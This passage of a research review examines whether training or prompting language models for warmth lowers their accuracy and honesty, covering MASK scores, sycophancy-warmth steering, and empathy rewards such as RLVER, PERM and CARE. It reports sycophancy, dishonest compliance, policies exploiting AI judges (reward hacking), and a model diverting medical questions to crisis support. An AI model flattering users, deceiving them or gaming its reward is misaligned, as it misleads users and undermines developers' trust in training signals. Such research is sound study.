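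Even so, honesty on MASK fell in all three models, from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen3 and from 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek. Little in the paper's title or conclusion suggests this. The test has only 125 items, so each change has a margin of error of about 11 or 12 percentage points either way if we treat the scores before and after training as independent samples. Llama's fall is too large to be chance, DeepSeek's is borderline and Qwen3's could easily be chance.

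A mismatch between training and test doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the smaller training set contained no general-knowledge quizzes either, yet TriviaQA scores fell by at most 3 points. Training for warmth could itself have lowered MASK scores, since a model that has learned to be supportive may be more likely to write the false article a user wants.

But without a neutral version of the training, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the warmth. The ShareGPT training had this control, and the warm models were more honest than the original-tone models in all three cases. MASK scores also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to tone. For example, Qwen3's score doubled after training on ChatGPT's unaltered answers.

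### Matching tone to the task

Shi and colleagues propose using warmth only where it helps. In the test-like data, about 17 per cent of the examples had a warm tone, and all of those were about mental health. Direct answers made up 40 per cent, professional ones 29 per cent and firm ones 15 per cent.

Models trained to match their tone to the task were more honest on MASK than uniformly warm models in all six comparisons across the two datasets. This is the clearest benefit of the training, though it may come from the firm examples, which teach a model to correct mistaken users, rather than from the reduced warmth. Llama also resisted users' opinions more often, but the rate rose only from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent.

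With the test-like data, however, the matched-tone models lost slightly more accuracy on average than the warm ones, and the matched-tone Llama's coding score fell 11 points. Qwen3 became less empathetic and gave fewer safe responses. The results are too mixed to support the abstract's claim that this training improves both empathy and reliability.

### Warmth from a prompt

A developer can also make a model warmer without retraining it, by asking for warmth in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's message. This avoids the problem of forgetting, because the model stays the same. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after warm training. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, came when users had stated false beliefs.

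Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts, including the warm prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues, on Llama-8B and GPT-4o-mini. The table compares some of the Llama results.

| Test | Minimal prompt | Warm prompt | Accuracy first, then warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 74% | 58% | 80% |
| MedQA | 55% | 43% | 59% |
| Medical reasoning | 43% | 22% | 47% |
| School maths | 39% | 65% | 45% |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

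The results in the first three rows are hard to explain by shifts in training data, because this experiment involved no training. TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice, so friendly wording can't have hidden correct answers. Maths scores probably improved because the long prompt encouraged the model to work through its reasoning, as the researchers suggest.

Warmth may not explain all of the accuracy lost under the warm prompt, because the minimal prompt includes an instruction to focus on accuracy and the warm prompt doesn't mention it. A moderately warm prompt that also included an instruction to be accurate lowered Llama's score by less than 1 point on TruthfulQA and 2 on MedQA. The prompt that put accuracy first made Llama more accurate and slightly more empathetic than the minimal prompt did, but far less empathetic than the warm prompt did.

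GPT-4o-mini was less affected. The warm prompt lowered its TruthfulQA score by 1 point and its MedQA score by 2. Its TriviaQA score fell from 73 to 62 per cent, but that test requires an exact match with a stored answer, so it can penalise a correct answer in chatty wording.

### Emotional questions

To study users' emotions separately, Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT from 1,664 questions in ten of their tests. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each question, producing 13,312 emotional versions. They tested Llama and DeepSeek on these, as well as the warm and matched-tone models trained on the test-like data.

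Users' emotions did not consistently lower the warm models' scores more than the originals'. When users were sad, for example, the original DeepSeek model's score fell by 7 points in maths and 9 in medical reasoning, while the warm version's fell by 3 and 4. On TruthfulQA, however, the original's score rose by 3 points and the warm version's fell by 3. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that sadness widened the gap between warm and original models, but their models had learned a stronger form of warmth and answered in their own words.

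Overall, emotion hurt medical reasoning most, lowering scores in five of the six models. The original Llama had not been trained to be warmer, but its score still fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes directed users to crisis support instead of answering the medical question.

Honesty on MASK rose in all six models when the request included an emotional sentence. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes a model more careful. But in most of the models the increase was larger when that sentence came last, so they may have responded to the user's distress instead of writing the false article requested.

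### Separating warmth from agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate because they tend to occur together in human writing. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) looked for this link inside Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They found directions in the model's internal numbers that correspond to each trait, then shifted those numbers along these directions as it answered.

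Pushing towards warmth raised the warmth score from 61.5 to 66.0 and left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5 instead of 85.0. Pushing away from sycophancy lowered that score to 46.0 but also cut warmth to 26.5. When the researchers adjusted the directions so that they no longer overlapped, they could bring warmth back up to 43.0 with sycophancy at 51.5. The traits were therefore partly separable, but reducing sycophancy still reduced warmth. The evidence that adding warmth doesn't add sycophancy is weaker, because the model was already so sycophantic that its score had little room to rise.

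Current models show a similar trade-off, but a good prompt removes much of it. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having an AI user pressure them over five messages, for example by insisting on a false claim or seeking undeserved praise. An AI judge marked each conversation separately for sycophancy and for failing to acknowledge the user's feelings properly. The table shows the failure rates for two of the models.

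| Model and failure | No special prompt | Accuracy prompt | Prompt for accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64% | 7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, poor acknowledgement | 5.5% | 42% | under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, poor acknowledgement | 0.9% | 15.5% | under 2% |

Pulipaka and colleagues tried the combined prompt on four models, instructing them to stay firm under pressure and to show warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. It reduced sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four without making them colder. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy further, so some trade-off remained.

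The researchers tuned the combined prompt to do well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also advise against using their judge as a reward model, even though it scores honesty and warmth separately, because a policy could learn to exploit it.

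## Training on an AI judge's empathy scores

Most of the warm models in the previous experiments learned their manner by imitation, without a critic rewarding it. Other researchers have trained models by reinforcement learning with a critic that mainly scores emotion. If rewarding a pleasant manner reduces skill, the effect should be clearest in these models.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

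In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to improve a simulated user's mood. They began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and prepared 500 scenarios in which someone brings a problem to a friend. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the person with the problem. Its instructions describe the person's character, the background to the problem and a hidden wish, such as for useful advice or praise.

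In each turn of a conversation, the policy writes a reply, and the simulator predicts how it would make the person feel. The simulator then raises or lowers a mood score between 0 and 100 and writes the person's next message to match that mood. The conversation ends after a set number of turns, or earlier if the score reaches zero. The reward for the whole conversation is the final mood score divided by 100.

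The researchers trained the policy on this reward with GRPO and with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). With each, they trained one version that had to write down its thoughts before every reply and one that did not. They call the rewards "verifiable", but the mood score is a language model's estimate, and there is no known answer to check it against.

The best version was trained with PPO and wrote out its reasoning. On the Sentient Benchmark, a set of 100 new scenarios with the same kind of simulated user, its final mood score averaged 79.2, compared with 13.3 for the original model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 79.9.

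Some of this gain may be specific to the simulator, because DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The ordinary simulated user sometimes cheered up after general encouragement, even when the reply missed what they wanted. When the researchers tested the trained model on a stricter simulated user, who revealed less and wanted replies that met their hidden wish, its score dropped to 59.6.

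The hidden wishes also affect what the policy learns. In half of the training scenarios, the user wants advice, analysis or help with self-reflection, so a good reply needs more than sympathy. In 57 scenarios, the user wants praise. In another 66, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants agreement. Agreeing should raise that user's mood whether or not they were at fault, so these scenarios reward sycophancy directly. Wang and colleagues did not report testing for sycophancy.

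The training made the model offer praise and deeper expressions of empathy more often, while advice stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (replies focused on solutions) to +5 (replies focused on empathy), the best version moved from the solution end to about +4.

### Three sides of empathy

Shi and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with the same starting model, using PERM, an earlier method for rewarding empathy. For each user message, the policy writes a short analysis of the user's situation and feelings, then a reply. A judge, GLM-4-9B-chat, scores how well the analysis captures the user's point of view, how warmly and well the reply expresses care, and whether the reply meets the user's unspoken need.

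After rescaling the marks to run from 0 to 1, the researchers combine them with a harmonic mean:

$$E = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}}$$

Here a, b and c are the three marks. If they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their ordinary average is 0.7 but their harmonic mean is 0.54. Raising the weak mark by 0.1 would add 0.095 to the harmonic mean, while raising a strong mark by the same amount would add only 0.011. The policy therefore gains nearly nine times as much by raising its weakest mark, and warm wording can't make up for misunderstanding the user.

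The harmonic mean doesn't reward accuracy, because none of the three marks measures it. The full reward includes another term, multiplied by 0.5, for which the same judge rates accuracy, clarity, efficiency and two other qualities, but the judge has no correct answer to compare the reply with. A further term penalises very long replies.

After 500 training steps, the model's average empathy score on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, despite an instruction in the test prompt to avoid emotional language. Its factual recall score on TriviaQA fell from 35 to 29 per cent, and its honesty score on MASK fell from 26 to 20 per cent.

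This is the pattern that people critical of empathy rewards would expect, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one run of one model. A 6-point fall on a test as small as MASK could easily be chance. The fall on TriviaQA was about 30 questions out of 500, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. Some of that fall may reflect chattier wording, which TriviaQA's exact matching penalises. On two multiple-choice tests, the score for medical knowledge rose by 2 points and the score for avoiding common misconceptions stayed the same.

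### Maths and coding held up

In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed empathy reward is a mistake because people need different kinds of support as a conversation goes on. In their method, CARE, a model writes a new rubric for each turn, dividing the weight between understanding the user's situation, responding to their feelings and helping them act. A judge then uses the rubric to score replies from the model being trained.

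CARE is an attempt to teach a critic when kindness is part of doing the task well. The researchers trained its rubric writer partly on people's choices between replies. The rubric writer learned to give the most weight to feelings early in a conversation and to understanding from about the eighth turn. It also gave feelings more weight when the user was upset.

The table compares three models trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers used different tests of maths and coding, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

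| Training | Maths | Coding | Factual recall | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVER, best version | 77.8 → 76.6 | 26.7 → 28.0 | – | – |
| PERM-style run | 87 → 87 | 45 → 49 | 35 → 29 | 26 → 20 |
| CARE | 73.6 → 73.6 | 49.1 → 51.4 | – | – |

Huang and colleagues also applied CARE to three larger models. Across all four models, coding scores rose by 5.83 points on average and maths scores by 0.05. Instruction following improved in two models and got worse in the other two.

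RLVER's other versions had similar results. In all four, coding scores rose by 1.3 to 6.6 points and maths scores fell by 0.4 to 2.6 points. The largest fall in maths was only 13 problems out of 500.

These results are good evidence against the claim that rewarding empathy ruins a model's general abilities. They don't contradict the PERM-style run, where maths also held steady and coding also improved, but scores fell on tests of factual recall and honesty. The RLVER and CARE experiments did not include such tests. A model could keep its coding ability and still become more reluctant to tell an upset person something unwelcome.

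The gains in coding also need explaining, since conversations about grief and family quarrels don't teach programming. Reinforcement learning may have made the models more careful or consistent in general, or the improvement may depend on how the researchers ran the tests. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 26.7 on LiveCodeBench in Wang and colleagues' tests and 49.1 in Huang and colleagues', so the set-up evidently affects scores a great deal.

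### Rewards with more than an empathy score

A developer can also make empathy only part of the reward. In Yuan, Cui and colleagues' *Kardia-R1* (2025), the policy writes its understanding of the user, its reasoning, a label for the user's emotion and a reply. A third of the reward is for following this layout, and another third is for choosing the correct emotion label, which a program can check against the dataset. The rest comes from an AI judge's marks for relevance, fluency, empathy, safety and staying in character, so the policy can earn two thirds of the reward without sounding kind.

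The researchers first trained the model to imitate good conversations, then used reinforcement learning with this reward. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average empathy mark was 2.59 at the start, 3.74 after imitation and 3.79 after reinforcement learning, so imitation produced about 96 per cent of the gain. Reinforcement learning improved the mark for staying in character more, from 4.39 to 4.64. Three psychology experts preferred Kardia-R1's replies to GPT-4o's, but they did not compare them with replies from the version trained only by imitation, so their preference is weak evidence of the reward's effect.

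In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two judges of their own. One infers from the conversation what kind of support the user wants, then compares a reply from the model being trained with a reference reply of middling quality. The reward is 1 if the model's reply is better and 0 otherwise, so making a reply more effusive once it beats the reference doesn't increase the reward.

The second judge decides whether a reply sounds like a person or a machine. When the researchers used a general-purpose language model for this, the policy learned to exploit it, and the reward kept rising while the replies became strange. The researchers then trained a specialised judge on replies placed in the wrong conversations as well as the right ones, because a judge that ignored context could reward a reply that sounded human but made no sense.

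Zhang and colleagues also criticise the simulator behind RLVER for using one model to both play the user and score the conversation. In their own evaluation, the model playing the user isn't given the marking criteria, which should make it less likely to drift towards replies that produce high scores.

### Good support or warm wording?

A high empathy score is useful only if the judge can recognise good support. Huang and colleagues used newer judges to retest several models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the Sentient Benchmark and EQBench3. EQBench3 tests emotional intelligence and gives separate marks for qualities such as warmth and psychological insight. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

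| Model | Sentient Benchmark | EQBench3 overall | Warmth | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.6 | 43.4 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| PERM | 9.3 | 47.1 | 7.2 | 11.7 |
| Kardia-R1 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| RLVER | 53.1 | 44.0 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| CARE | 98.9 | 59.6 | 7.2 | 13.6 |

RLVER's training greatly improved scores on the benchmark that resembles it, even with a new judge, but barely improved them on EQBench3. Kardia-R1 scored lower than the untrained model on EQBench3. The other two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, gave similar results. A large gain on one empathy test is therefore weak evidence of a general improvement in emotional support. Huang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, but the difference between the two benchmarks is large enough to take seriously.

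CARE's results suggest that judges don't reward only warm wording. Its overall score rose by 16 points while its warmth score barely changed, and most of the individual scores that rose were for substance. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, warmth fell from 9.7 to 7.8 and insight rose from 6.4 to 8.0. When the researchers applied CARE to larger models, warmth also rose slightly.

Fifteen human annotators with backgrounds in psychology also preferred CARE's replies. They chose between unlabelled replies from CARE, RLVER and MICA, another method for training on long support conversations. Excluding ties, they chose CARE 51.5 per cent of the time, RLVER 24.6 per cent and MICA 23.9 per cent.

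The AI judges had agreed that CARE was best, but rated MICA far above RLVER. On the Sentient Benchmark, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave MICA 83.5 and RLVER 53.1. The annotators' choices show no such gap. The comparison isn't exact, because the annotators judged single replies while the benchmark scores whole conversations. The annotators also chose only the best of three, so their choices don't directly rank the other two. Still, a developer who relied on the benchmark could put a lot of work into an improvement that people barely notice.

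Even CARE's rubrics match human choices only moderately well. On 166 pairs of replies that the rubric writer had not seen in training, a judge using its rubrics agreed with people's choice in 59.4 per cent of pairs, disagreed in 29.1 per cent and scored the rest as ties. With rubrics from the untrained writer, the judge agreed in 49.3 per cent and disagreed in 36.8 per cent.

### Close comparisons are the hard ones

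Shi and colleagues tested empathy judges more directly by asking people to rate replies to the same question. GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and a detached one, similar in length and practical content, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short neutral one. In one example, a user moving house has packed all the cutlery and has no fork for a takeaway. Both of GPT-4o's replies suggest chopsticks or asking a neighbour, but only the empathetic one acknowledges the frustration and tells the user not to be too hard on themselves.

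Each person saw only one reply to a given question and rated its empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers used the median rating for each reply to decide which of two replies was more empathetic, then checked how often each automatic judge agreed.

| Judge | Empathetic or short neutral reply | Empathetic or detached reply of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 60% |
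| Small model trained on empathy ratings | 91% | 61% |
| Automatic score for warm language | 12% | 51% |

The language models recognised the obvious differences almost perfectly, but did much worse when the replies were similar. GPT-4o agreed with people on only 50 per cent of the close comparisons about everyday problems, such as stress and grief, and on 71 per cent of those about factual questions. The near-perfect scores in the first column may not reflect much skill, because the empathetic replies were also longer, and a judge that always chose the longer reply could have done just as well.

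Only three to five people rated each reply, and people use the scale differently, so some of the judge's disagreement with the human ratings on close pairs must come from noise in those ratings. But close pairs matter most for training, because the replies that GRPO compares are often similar. If the judge consistently preferred longer replies or a stock expression of sympathy, it would do more harm there than if it made random mistakes.

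### The missing neutral reward

Neither the PERM-style run nor the skill tests of RLVER and CARE included a model trained in the same way on a reward that ignores emotion. Without one, we can't tell whether the empathy reward caused the falls in factual recall and honesty, or the gains in coding. In Shi and colleagues' own imitation experiment, models trained on conversations left in their original tone also lost accuracy, so some of the falls may come from further training rather than from the empathy reward.

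The PERM-style run would be easy to repeat with such a control. The researchers could remove only the harmonic mean from the reward and keep the terms for length and general quality, along with the same messages, algorithm and number of steps. They would need several runs of each version to separate a real difference from chance. If only the models trained with the empathy reward lost factual recall or honesty, that reward would be the likely cause.

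RLVER's effect on honesty would be easier to check because Wang and colleagues have released their trained models. Other researchers could run the factual recall and honesty tests on those models without training new ones.
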